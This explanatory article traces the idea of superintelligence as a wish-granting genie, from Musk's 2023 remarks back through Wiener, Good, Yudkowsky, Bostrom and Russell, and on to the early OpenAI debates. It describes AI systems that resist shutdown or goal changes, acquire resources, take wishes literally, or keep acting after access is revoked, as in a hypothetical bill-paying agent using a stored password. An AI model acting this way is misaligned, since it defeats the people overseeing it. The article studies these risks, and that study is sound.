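# Superintelligence as a double-edged sword: the genie analogy, the harms feared, and the debate among technology leaders

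## What it means to call superintelligence a genie and a double-edged sword

The genie analogy compares a very capable artificial intelligence (AI) to a spirit that grants wishes. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, made the comparison on 23 May 2023 in an interview at the Wall Street Journal's CEO Council Summit, where he also called superintelligence a "double-edged sword". Superintelligence means an AI system that far outperforms the best humans in practically every intellectual task. Nobody had built one when Musk spoke, and people now dispute whether anyone has since. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar, meaning an AI system that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Speakers define AGI in different ways, and some use the two terms almost interchangeably.

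The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had both used the image before Musk, but he took it to large audiences. Over the following six months, he repeated the sword, the genie or both to US senators, a British prime minister and a New York business conference.

### Musk's remarks in 2023

Press accounts quote the key sentence of the May interview differently. Fox Business' *Elon Musk raises concerns over advanced AI* quotes Musk as describing "a genie that can grant you everything that can also do anything" and saying that this "necessarily presents a danger". Business Insider's shorter version omits "necessarily" and the words about doing anything. The longer wording outlines an argument, while the shorter one is closer to a plain warning.

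Musk also told his interviewer, the Journal's Thorold Barker, that advanced AI might either eliminate humanity or constrain its growth. Those two outcomes come close to the usual definition of an existential risk, which covers human extinction and the permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. Musk seemed to think constraint was more likely. Fox Business reported that he did not expect AI to try to destroy everyone but thought it might put people under "strict controls". Business Insider quotes him on an "uber-nanny" that takes charge to keep humans safe. He called the likelihood of annihilation small but not zero, and in the same interview predicted an era of abundance.

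Edgerton (2023), in *Elon Musk tells senators AI is a double-edged sword*, reported that Musk described AI as a potentially tremendous source of good and warned of its dangers in the same remarks at a Senate forum in Washington on 13 September.

Musk returned to the genie analogy on 2 November, in a conversation with Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, at Lancaster House in London. Sunak had just hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. Musk said that AI would most likely have a positive effect and could end scarcity of goods and services, but then raised what he called the magic genie problem. In the transcript that Skeptic published, he says that stories about a genie who grants every wish usually "don't end well", and adds, "Be careful what you wish for, including wishes." The last two words look like a slip of the tongue, but Euronews (2023) printed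 them too. They could mean that the warning covers the wish to have a genie at all.

Musk returned to the image when Sunak asked about jobs. He said this genie has no limit of three wishes and everyone will have access to it, which he called "both good and bad". The difficulty he had in mind here was that people who can have anything they ask for may struggle to find meaning in their lives, even if the genie never makes a mistake.

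On 29 November the journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin interviewed Musk at the New York Times' DealBook Summit and asked how far his own AI work had come. Musk, who had founded the company xAI earlier that year, explained that he had not started sooner because he was unsure "which edge of the double-edged sword would be sharper" (Rev, 2023). He contrasted AI with sustainable energy and the settlement of other planets, which he considered entirely good, and with satellite internet, which he considered almost entirely good. The satellite example is shaky, because Musk said a moment later that his network had helped halt the Russian advance in Ukraine, and a technology that can turn a battle harms the losing side.

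### Why the benefit and the danger grow together

Both images assume that a superintelligence would be able to do harm as well as good. A genie that can grant any wish can bring about any outcome, including terrible ones. Since nothing limits its power, people's safety has to depend on something else, such as how they phrase their wishes or whether the genie is willing to obey.

Medicine is one example. Soha's *Tỷ phú Elon Musk khẳng định AI sẽ bùng nổ quy mô*, a Vietnamese news report, says that Musk told the American businessman Ron Baron in November 2026 that superintelligence would more than satisfy every human need and give everyone better health care than the best now available. To do that, a system would have to predict how viruses spread and how molecules act on the body, and someone who wanted to start an epidemic would need the same predictions. Weakening the system enough to make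 it useless to an attacker would probably make it less useful to doctors too.

Saying that such a system "necessarily presents a danger" means that harm is possible, without specifying how likely it is. Musk himself was fairly optimistic. *Elon Musk says AI will create a future* (Taylor, 2023) reports that he told Sunak AI would on balance be a force for good, though the probability of it going bad "is not 0%". The argument is strongest for a system that can do literally everything. In a less capable system, the good and bad abilities may be separable to some degree. A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, or leave hazardous material out of its training data. Testing is needed to find out how well such measures work, and the answer may differ between, say, biology and computer security.

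The sword is the less informative of the two images. It conveys that one object can both help and hurt, and can serve a good owner or a bad one, but a sword does nothing until someone picks it up. A genie hears a request, interprets it and then acts, often where the wisher cannot watch, and things can go wrong at each step.

### Three dangers: bad wording, bad intentions and loss of control

If a superintelligence could carry out any instruction, a good outcome would still depend on three conditions. The instruction has to express what the person means, the person has to mean no harm, and the system has to keep taking instructions, including the instruction to stop. Any one of these conditions can fail even if the others are met.

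The badly worded wish stands for the danger that an AI does what someone said rather than what they meant. Suppose an office worker tells an assistant program to get her inbox down to zero by Friday. She wants answers sent and appointments made, but the program deletes every message, which satisfies the literal request. Such misunderstandings are rare between people because a human assistant knows many things that nobody bothers to say, such as that the messages are there for a reason. A more capable program might understand the request better, but it would also have more ways to satisfy it literally and could do more damage before anyone noticed. Alignment is researchers' term for the work of making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what people intend.

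In the harmful wish, which specialists usually call misuse, a person, group or state deliberately uses an obedient AI to do harm. The AI may work perfectly, as when a swindler has a program imitate a young man's voice, telephone his grandmother and beg for money. Better wording would not prevent the harm, because the wisher meant exactly what he said. In May 2023, Musk gave the example of people using AI on social media to manipulate public opinion (Prakash, 2023, *Elon Musk weighs in on a Google and Microsoft search rival*). He also expected governments to use AI in weapons first, according to Fox Business.

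Loss of control is the danger that AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. For example, a program that pays a small firm's bills might make an error, leading the bookkeeper to withdraw its access to the bank account. The program could then log in with a colleague's password that it had stored earlier and keep paying. A program that aims to get the bills paid can treat the loss of access as an obstacle without bearing the firm any ill will. Unlike in the case of the emptied inbox, somebody noticed the mistake and gave a clear order to stop, but the order had no effect.

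Musk touched on this in London, where he argued for an off switch that would put humanoid robots into a "safe state" (The Irish News, 2023). He also gave Sunak a reason the problem is hard, describing a current AI model as a "gigantic file of inscrutable numbers". Engineers cannot read it to find out what it will do, as they can with ordinary software. They have to run it and watch, and a test covers only the situations the testers thought of.

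One of the three dangers can also lead to another. Musk's uber-nanny, for example, begins as a badly worded wish, because somebody asks for people to be safe but forgets to ask that they stay free. It becomes loss of control when those people object and find that they cannot switch it off. A harmful wish can also end in loss of control, if a government builds a system to dominate its rivals and then cannot restrain it.

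Distinguishing the dangers matters because their remedies conflict. A genie that always obeys is the best protection against loss of control, but it is also the most dangerous kind to give a swindler. A genie that refuses harmful wishes has to disobey somebody, and someone must decide which wishes count as harmful. At present that decision falls largely to frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Musk's hopeful picture of a genie for everyone has the same difficulty, because wide access would spread the benefits but also give a genie to every person with a harmful wish.

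### The genie out of the bottle

The common saying about the genie and the bottle makes a different point, that once people know how to make something and have spread it, they cannot return to the time before. Fortune (2023), in a piece on AI executives who call their own products terrifying, wrote that nobody can put the genie back. TechRadar's *'With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon'* describes AI as out of the bottle with "no turning back". The saying applies to harmless inventions as much as to dangerous ones, and it does not address whether the genie is obedient, its owner decent or the wish properly phrased.

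At the DealBook Summit, Musk mixed the two ideas. He said a person may think they want a magic genie, but "once that genie's out of the bottle, it's hard to ...". When Sorkin asked whether it was out already, Musk replied that it was poking its head out. Mixing the ideas is understandable, because all three dangers are worse if people can't undo a mistake and learn from it.

How easily a company can withdraw an AI system depends partly on who holds the files. A company that runs a model only on its own computers can withdraw it quickly, but once it has published the files for anyone to download, it cannot recall the copies. In his talk with Sunak, Musk estimated that such open systems trailed closed ones by six to twelve months. He expected them to eventually approach human-level intelligence and perhaps pass it, and admitted that he did not quite know what to do about that.

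### How close such systems are at the end of 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He developed the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. He credits Claude with the crucial steps and wrote that near the end it "far outpaced me", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. A day later, the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Lean is a language in which computers check proofs step by step.

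Musk concluded from this that superintelligence had arrived, and declared so on his platform X on 22 November, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI*. At DealBook he had predicted that in less than three years an AI would be able to write a novel as good as J. K. Rowling's, discover new physics or invent new technology, and he made the announcement a week before that period ended. The AI researcher Yann LeCun answered that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice. Neither man's evidence settles whether superintelligence has arrived under the definition given above, because one proof, however hard, falls well short of practically every intellectual task, and driving is largely a physical skill. The proof does show that an AI system can now take the lead over a specialist in at least one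 of the most demanding kinds of intellectual work.

It is also an unusually clear example of a granted wish. The formal proof is about 17 million lines long, and the Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands it. Mathematicians can still rely on it because they could state exactly what they wanted. But as Hindustan Times explained before the certification, Lean confirms only that an argument proves the claim at the top of the file, not that the claim is really Riemann's. Two more tools had to compare the theorem with Mathlib's own statement of the hypothesis. Someone who asks an AI to run a hospital well, or to keep a country safe, has no such statement to check the result against.

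## From folk tales to a theory of wish-granting machines, 1960 to 2014

### Wiener's literal-minded machines

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of communication and control in machines and living things. In a lecture in Chicago in December 1959, he attacked the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the article he adapted from the lecture, Wiener cited programs that learned to play checkers. After 10 to 20 hours of training and play, such a program could beat the person who had written it, sometimes with tactics he had not foreseen.

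Wiener worried mainly about speed. People normally rely on feedback, looking at the result of what they do and correcting themselves. If a machine works faster than they can follow, an off switch is not much help because they will not know when to press it. He compared them to a patient who has healthy muscles but cannot stand because he cannot feel where his legs are. A factory owner who programs his plant to make as many bottles as possible may go bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener also thought armies would probably use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Nobody could train such a machine on real nuclear wars, so it would have to learn from war games, and it might then win on points while destroying the country it was supposed to defend. He wrote that people who start a process they cannot interrupt should be sure they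 have given the machine "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

In his short 1964 book *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener developed the point through "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story by the English writer W. W. Jacobs. A sergeant-major back from India shows an elderly couple a dried paw that grants three wishes to each of three owners. The husband wishes for £200. Soon afterwards, a man from the factory where their son works tells them that the machinery has killed him and that the company, without admitting responsibility, is offering them £200. They wish for their son to come back. That night they hear knocking and somehow know that it is his ghost, so they use the third wish to send it away.

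Wiener wrote that magic in such stories grants what you ask for, not what you should have asked for or what you intended. The father never said that the money must not come from his son's death. Wiener expected the same of learning machines because of how they learn. A learning program has a measure of success, such as winning a game under the rules, and it adjusts itself to score better on that measure. Anything the measure leaves out has no effect on the adjustments. A human general knows without being told that his own side should survive the war, but a machine will account for this only if somebody includes it in the definition of victory.

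The story fits the argument imperfectly. As the writer Samuel Arbesman notes in his own retelling, the paw's maker meant it to show that fate rules people's lives and that those who interfere suffer, so it grants the £200 in about the cruellest way available. A machine that merely took wishes literally would have no bias toward cruelty, and most ways of obtaining £200 kill nobody. Wiener's comparison holds only if harmful methods are common among the effective ones, or become more common as the machine gets more powerful. Wiener did not really show this, and later writers had to supply the argument.

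His genie is different again. In the *Arabian Nights* tale that he retells, a fisherman opens a sealed jar and releases a jinni who has decided, over centuries of imprisonment, to kill whoever frees him. In 1960 Wiener had listed this tale among those in which magic grants wishes literally, but the jinni grants no wishes, so the tale is closer to one about loss of control. It also ends happily, because the fisherman flatters the jinni into showing how he fitted inside the jar and then closes it again. Wiener illustrated misuse with the Slave of the Lamp, who obeys any order and never reproves his master. He thought that some powerful men, whom he called gadget worshippers, would be delighted to replace their subordinates with machines like that.

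Wiener defined sorcery as the use of great powers for selfish or base ends, and called it "a two-edged sword, and sooner or later it will cut you deep". The sentence is on the same page as the tale of the fisherman and the jinni, so Musk's two images appeared together in print almost sixty years before his interview.

Wiener also considers a remedy in the book, saying he would hate to ride in the first self-steering car unless it had a handle that let him take over. He had less faith in failsafe devices. An engineer can design a pump to fail by emptying itself rather than exploding, but only after recognising that explosion is the danger. Wiener added that people had so far escaped harm from badly stated aims largely because they lacked the power to carry them very far.

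### Good's last invention

Wiener's examples were machines with one job, such as playing checkers or making bottles. The British statistician Irving John Good, who had broken German codes with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, described a machine that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). His description is close to the present meaning of superintelligence. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. The current term for the process is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement.

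According to Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), Turing said in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip people and that we should expect them to take control at some stage, and Good sketched the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1959.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat complains in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote the passage often drop this proviso. The proviso is circular, because people could trust the machine's advice about how to control it only if the machine was already on their side.

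Barrat overstates Good's argument by calling it a proof. Good gives a sound reason to think that a machine better than people at designing machines could improve on itself at least once, but he does not show that later improvements would be as easy. If each generation were much harder to design than the one before, progress could slow down even as the designers got cleverer. New chips also need factories, and many ideas need experiments that can't be rushed.

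Good's view of the machine reversed. Good (1962) wrote that there should eventually be only one such "oracle", under United Nations control, because several might come into conflict. He opened his 1965 paper by saying that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In 1998, in a biographical note for an award, he wrote that he now suspected the word "survival" should be "extinction". After Good's death, Barrat found the note among his papers. Good had become more pessimistic about the people building the machines, without discovering anything new about the machines themselves. He expected competition between countries to prevent people from stopping a machine takeover.

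### Yudkowsky's outcome pump

*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, Anna Salamon and colleagues, starts from Good's intelligence explosion and describes the purpose of their organisation, the Singularity Institute, as reducing the risk that such an explosion causes a catastrophe. The institute later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky had already written the most detailed account of what can go wrong with a wish, *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007).

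The essay describes an imaginary device called an outcome pump. It contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs, and the user can set how likely a reset is after each outcome. Suppose the user sets the pump to reset time with a probability of 99% after heads and 1% after tails, then flips a fair coin. Only 1% of heads survive, compared with 99% of tails, so the coin comes up tails with odds of 99 to 1. The user can also make a reset steadily less likely as some quantity rises. The pump will then tend to push that quantity as high as it can go, even if the user doesn't know how high that is.

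In the thought experiment, your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, and you are in a wheelchair and cannot reach her. The pump does not understand English, but it has a scanner, so you hold up her photograph and set the chance of a reset to fall as her distance from the centre of the building grows. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air, rapidly increasing that distance. The pump has an emergency button for regrets, and its default settings make any future in which you press it extremely unlikely. A burning beam falls on you before you can reach the button. Leaving the button unpressed was supposed to indicate your approval, but a user who is unable to press it also meets that condition.

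If you try again and forbid explosions, your mother might fall out of a window and break her neck. Each new clause blocks only one bad path. Yudkowsky argues that the original wish sounds safe because people never consider the plans they would find abhorrent. A neighbour who hears "get my mother out" does not have to rule out blowing up the house. The full wish also includes much that nobody would think to say. You want her healthy as well as alive, and preferably not terrified. You would accept the death of the family dog to save her, but probably not the death of another person. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish smaller than an entire human morality is safe.

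He divides genies into three kinds. A wisher can safely tell the first kind, "I wish for you to do what I should wish for." No wish is safe with the second kind, which includes the outcome pump. The third kind is not very powerful or intelligent. A genie of the first kind has to share all the wisher's standards of judgement, and the wisher then hardly needs to make a wish.

The pump partly repairs the weakness in "The Monkey's Paw". Nobody designed it to punish the user, and it causes the explosion only because that is a very effective way to increase a distance. But the division into three leaves out many intermediate cases. A powerful genie might share most of our standards, ask when it was unsure and avoid drastic methods. A firefighter can be safe to call without agreeing with you about everything. Yudkowsky's conclusion is most convincing for a device that searches through every physically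 possible future, as the pump in his story does.

In May 2024 he added a note at the top of the essay because people had cited it as evidence that he once expected superintelligent machines to have trouble understanding human values. He denies that he or MIRI held this view. The pump is not an AI and understands nothing. He says the essay is about how much information it takes to specify what people value, and therefore how much a machine's goals must contain. A machine might predict human values perfectly and still have different goals.

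### Bostrom's oracle, genie, sovereign and tool

In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom made the genie a technical category. His book *Superintelligence* distinguishes four forms that a very capable AI might take. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign has an "open-ended mandate to operate in the world" and may pursue very long-term aims. A tool is a system not designed to pursue goals.

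A hospital that wants fewer infections could ask an oracle what causes them and then decide for itself what to do. It could order a genie to reorganise the cleaning schedule, after which the genie would stop and wait. A sovereign would have the standing task of keeping infections down, and it would keep changing things for years without asking. A tool would be more like a very good statistics program. In these terms, Musk's uber-nanny is a sovereign, while the genie he promised everyone when he spoke in London is much closer to Bostrom's genie.

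*Superintelligence 15*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, explains that Bostrom was reluctant to rank the four forms by safety, with the oracle near the top and the sovereign at the bottom, because each can more or less imitate the others. An oracle whose owners carry out whatever plan it recommends differs little from a genie. An oracle with aims of its own might also choose its answers to manipulate the people reading them, so Bostrom suggested comparing the answers of several oracles built differently. Even an honest oracle will answer a criminal's questions. A genie given a large enough command, such as ending poverty, would have to act on its own for so long that it would nearly be a sovereign. With a genie, a great deal also depends on who gives the commands.

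Bostrom thought it would help if a genie tried to follow the wisher's intentions rather than the exact words, and if it described what it was going to do before doing it. According to the guide, such a preview is limited because a large action has too many consequences to list, so the genie has to summarise them. If the genie is wrong about what the wisher values and does not know where it is wrong, it cannot tell which details to include. It may leave out the one feature the wisher would object to, and the wisher may then approve the plan.

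### Why most goals favour resources and survival

These problems arise when a machine pursues the goal somebody gave it. The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that nearly any goal would also lead a capable machine to pursue certain other goals. Bostrom developed the argument in *Superintelligence* under the name instrumental convergence.

The argument begins with a system that has a goal and chooses its actions by predicting which will best achieve it. Money, energy, computing power and access to information are useful for almost any goal, so the system has a reason to acquire them whether it is curing a disease or making paper clips. It also has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it could then no longer pursue its goal. It has a reason to prevent anyone from changing the goal, because a future version with a different goal would not pursue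 the present one. None of this requires the system to fear death or desire power. The bill-paying program in the previous section, which used a colleague's password after losing its access, would be a minor example.

The argument establishes less than people sometimes claim. A system with a reason to acquire resources or protect itself may have stronger reasons not to. A system asked to translate a letter gains almost nothing from acquiring a power station. Developers can also try to limit the goal, for instance by asking for the best answer within an hour on one computer, or to include obeying a stop order among the system's goals. The pressure to gain resources and survive is greatest when the goal is open-ended, the system plans far ahead, and more effort always yields a slightly better result. Bostrom's sovereign fits that description far better than his tool does. The full case for existential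 danger also depends on how likely people are to build such systems and whether they could permanently lose control of one.

### The King Midas problem

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the badly worded wish its best-known modern name, the King Midas problem, in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. The name refers to the king who asked that everything he touched turn to gold, then found that this included his food and his family. Russell had described the problem in more general terms in 2014. When a system optimises a measure that depends on only some variables, it will often push the others to extreme values, and the result may be very bad if people care about one of them.

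Wiener's use of "The Monkey's Paw" lacked this step. The machine can cause harm without preferring harmful methods, because the things it counts and the things it ignores often draw on the same limited supply of time, money or material. Any of that supply left for the things it ignores could still go toward the things it counts.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a machine runs a delivery service and has 10 units of effort to divide between deliveries, *d*, and safety, *s*, so that *d* + *s* = 10. People value the product *d* × *s*, because neither is worth anything to them without the other. The machine is built to maximise only *d*. If it starts with 5 units on each, the value to people is 25. A weak optimiser that moves one unit from safety to deliveries reaches *d* = 6 and *s* = 4, and the value falls to 24, a loss people might not notice. A strong optimiser reaches *d* = 10 and *s*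 = 0, and the value falls to 0.

The goal contains the same mistake in both cases, and only the machine's power to act on it has changed. Since *s* is 10 − *d*, the value equals 25 − (*d* − 5)². The loss is therefore the square of the distance from the best balance, so going one unit too far lowers the value by 1, two units by 4 and five units by 25.

If the service starts at *d* = 2, with too few deliveries, the value is 16. As the machine raises *d* to 5, the value climbs to 25, and everyone watching sees the machine doing what they wanted. The machine's goal was already wrong, but up to *d* = 5, raising *d* served both that goal and the right one.

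The result depends on how the example is set up. If people valued the sum of *d* and *s* instead of their product, the total would always be 10 and the machine's error would do them no harm. The Midas problem is severe only where people cannot do without something the machine's goal omits, and that thing competes with what the goal includes. This describes speed and safety on the road fairly well, but not many ordinary tasks, such as sorting photographs by date.

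### Would a truly intelligent machine misunderstand us?

Many people's first reaction to these stories is that a genie clever enough to grant the wish would also be clever enough to see what the wisher meant. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker makes this objection in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, written for a 2019 collection of essays about Wiener's earlier book *The Human Use of Human Beings*, which had already compared learning machines to a "djinnee". Pinker lists the standard examples, including an AI that floods a town because its task was to control the water level behind a dam, and one that turns the universe into paper clips. He calls such scenarios self-refuting because they assume that people are brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to put it in charge of everything without testing it. They also assume, he argues,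 that the AI could work out how to rewire human brains but would cause havoc through "elementary blunders of misunderstanding".

History supports Pinker on testing. He reports that death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95% since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century, because engineers and governments studied the accidents and changed their designs. But this method works only if people survive the accidents and learn from them. Wiener had made much the same point about failsafe devices, which protect only against dangers somebody has already recognised.

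In the delivery example, a company that tested its machine only between *d* = 2 and *d* = 5 would find nothing wrong. If it then raised the machine's power one unit at a time, it would see the value fall from 25 to 24 and then to 21, and could stop long before 0. Pinker's confidence is reasonable if AI gains power in small steps and companies respond to the first small losses, but much less so if Good was right about an intelligence explosion, or if competition discourages companies from stopping over a loss of 1 in 25.

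Pinker argues that the ability to interpret what a speaker intends is part of intelligence, not an extra that engineers might forget to install. This is a good answer to anyone who expects a superintelligence to be confused about whether the father in Jacobs' story wants his son alive. Some of Pinker's essay has dated. In particular, his claim that AI succeeds only at problems that need no stepwise or abstract reasoning is hard to maintain now that AI systems have reached gold-medal standard on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems. But his argument about misunderstanding has held up, because the better AI systems become at language, the less plausible it is that a very advanced one would fail to grasp an ordinary request.

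The usual reply had appeared six years earlier, in September 2013, when Rob Bensinger, a writer who worked with Yudkowsky at MIRI, published the essay "The genie knows, but doesn't care". Knowing what someone wants is a belief, and a belief changes what a system does only if it is relevant to one of the system's goals. Con artists, for example, often understand their victims' wishes extremely well. The delivery machine could know that people value *d* × *s*, and even write out the formula on request, while continuing to maximise *d*.

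Pinker supplies much of this reply himself. Earlier in the same essay he rejects the fear that clever machines would want to dominate us, because "being smart is not the same as wanting something". If goals are separate from intelligence, then intelligence guarantees neither a wish to dominate nor a wish to do what people meant. People also cannot count on correcting the goal once the machine is clever enough to understand the correction, because, by Omohundro's argument, a machine with the wrong goal has a reason to keep it.

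Bensinger's point shows that a system can understand what people want without aiming to do it, but not that this will usually happen. He and Yudkowsky wrote their essays before developers had large language models, when it was natural to imagine programmers writing down a goal and attaching it to a powerful reasoning machine. Developers now train a model on enormous amounts of human writing and then adjust it according to people's judgements of its answers. This training affects both how well the model understands what people mean and how it acts on that understanding. It might produce a system that aims to do what its users intend, or equally one that aims for whatever earns approval. The two would look the same for as long as the judges could tell good work from bad. Philosophical argument cannot settle which of these happens, or how often, and the behaviour of AI agents in the summer of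 2026 is better evidence.

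## Technology leaders take sides, 2014 to 2023

Company heads were reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence* within weeks of its publication in the summer of 2014. On 2 August, Musk tweeted that the book was worth reading and that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes" (quoted in Metz, 2018, *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*). Technology leaders argued in public over the next nine years about whether he was right, and several who agreed with him started companies to develop the AI they feared.

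### The first warnings, and a reply about Mars

In October 2014, Musk told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that if he had to guess, humanity's biggest existential threat was probably AI. "With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon," he said. Leaf (2017), in *Elon Musk Fears A.I*, also quotes his next remark, that the man in the stories with the pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon, and it "doesn't work out". The demon image conveys loss of control but, unlike the genie Musk preferred by 2023, it leaves out the benefits that would make anyone want to build such a system.

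Other famous people soon joined him. *Superintelligence FAQ* quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking's warning that superintelligence "could spell the end of the human race" and has Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates placing himself "in the camp that is concerned". Neither man opposed AI as such. Peckham, writing in Time in about 2016, reported that Gates welcomed less intelligent systems as a replacement for human labour but worried about the ones that might follow a few decades later. Gates's position has since been less clear. Asked in March 2023 whether "strong A.I." worried him, he answered, "It's fine, there's no threat," according to Mollman (2023), in *Elon Musk says A.I. is ‘quite dangerous technology’*. He may have been thinking of the chatbots of the day, since he went on to complain about people provoking them into foolish answers. Two months later he signed a statement about the risk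 of extinction.

Sam Altman gave a fuller argument in early 2015, when he was president of Y Combinator, a firm that funds and advises start-ups. He opened *Machine intelligence, part 1* by calling superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everyone. He restated Omohundro and Bostrom's argument in ordinary language, comparing the machine to people who wash their hands without wishing the bacteria any harm, and recommended Bostrom's book. He also said he had learned as a student in Stanford's AI lab that programs often reach their goals in ways nobody predicted.

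In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, Altman asked the US and all other governments to regulate the development of such systems. He wanted a new American agency to which companies would periodically show what their systems could do, without having to reveal how they worked. Beyond a certain point, companies might have to work only on computers cut off from any network, submit parts of their code to outside reviewers and have a person approve each round of self-improvement. He was not very optimistic that these rules would prevent anything except accidental errors.

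Altman proposed odder rules for the first superhuman system: it must cause humanity no direct or indirect harm, it should detect other such systems but take no action against them, and it should otherwise have no effect on the world. It is hard to see who would pay to build such a system, since it would be like a genie that grants no wishes. Altman admitted that nobody knew how to implement the rules. He wrote that regulation would ideally "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", with plenty of research money for groups that complied, but he did not explain how a regulator would tell the two apart. He thanked several people for reading drafts, "especially" Dario Amodei, an AI researcher who later co-founded Anthropic.

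The best-known reply to such warnings came from Andrew Ng, who had co-founded the research group Google Brain and was then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. In March 2015 he said that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. He was suggesting that the problem was remote and that nobody could usefully work on it yet. Few people disputed the first claim, and Altman thought superhuman machines were probably still decades away. Russell answered the second in *Human Compatible*, where he wrote that a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. Settlers would notice overpopulation building up over generations, but they would need air on the first day. Which comparison fits depends on how much warning people would get of danger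 from AI, and in 2015 neither man had much evidence about that.

### OpenAI as a counterweight to Google

In 2014, Google bought DeepMind, a London company that was one of the world's strongest AI laboratories. In May 2015, Altman emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes this email and one from 2016 in which Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be really bad news.

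In April 2026, Musk testified about OpenAI's origins in his lawsuit against the company. He said he had asked Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. Page replied that this would be fine as long as AI survived, and called Musk a "speciesist" for caring more about people, according to The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission*. Musk said he then considered what the opposite of Google would be, and settled on an open-source nonprofit. He gave this account under oath, but he had a stake in the outcome of the case. *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial* (Gold, Delouya and Maruf, 2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, replied that Musk himself had pushed for a for-profit structure and left when he could not get total control. The jury did not decide which account was true, because it found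 that Musk had sued too late, as Fortune (2026) reported.

OpenAI (2015) announced its founding on 11 December 2015 as a nonprofit research company, with Altman and Musk as co-chairs and $1 billion in commitments from its backers. The announcement comes close to the double-edged sword image, saying that the benefits of human-level AI are hard to fathom and that the damage it could do "if built or used incorrectly" is equally hard to imagine. OpenAI's remedy was to spread AI widely, as "an extension of individual human wills". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), which reproduced the text the same day, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) both quote the founders as wanting AI distributed as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". The word "safely", the only limit on distribution in that sentence, is missing from the version now on OpenAI's site.

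Six days later, Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) questioned openness as a remedy. If machines slowly reach and then surpass human intelligence, there will probably be many roughly equal AIs, and the main worry is who controls them. Openness helps in that case, because nobody can gain too much power by owning the only one. But an AI might instead go from the level of a cow to far beyond human ability within weeks. If a safe system were also harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would help the most careless group with enough computers. Openness therefore addresses the risk of one person hoarding the genie, but it may make loss of control and misuse worse.

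OpenAI's founders knew of this objection. When a correspondent sent Musk the essay in January 2016, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied in an email that later became public. He wrote that the company should become less open as it got closer to building AI. The "open" in its name, he said, meant that everyone should share the benefits, which did not require sharing the science. Musk answered, "Yup." In another email that April, Musk gave his reason for creating OpenAI, writing that "a powerful technology is a double-edged sword" and that its power should not belong to any one company or person. He was using the sword image about AI seven years before the interview that made it well known.

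### Musk and Zuckerberg

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, tried to change Musk's mind over dinner at his home in Palo Alto on 19 November 2014. He also invited two of Facebook's leading AI researchers and two other executives. Yann LeCun, who ran the company's AI laboratory, told Metz that Musk held to his view, saying, "I genuinely believe this is dangerous." A few weeks later Musk called LeCun to ask for the names of top AI researchers who could work on Tesla's self-driving cars.

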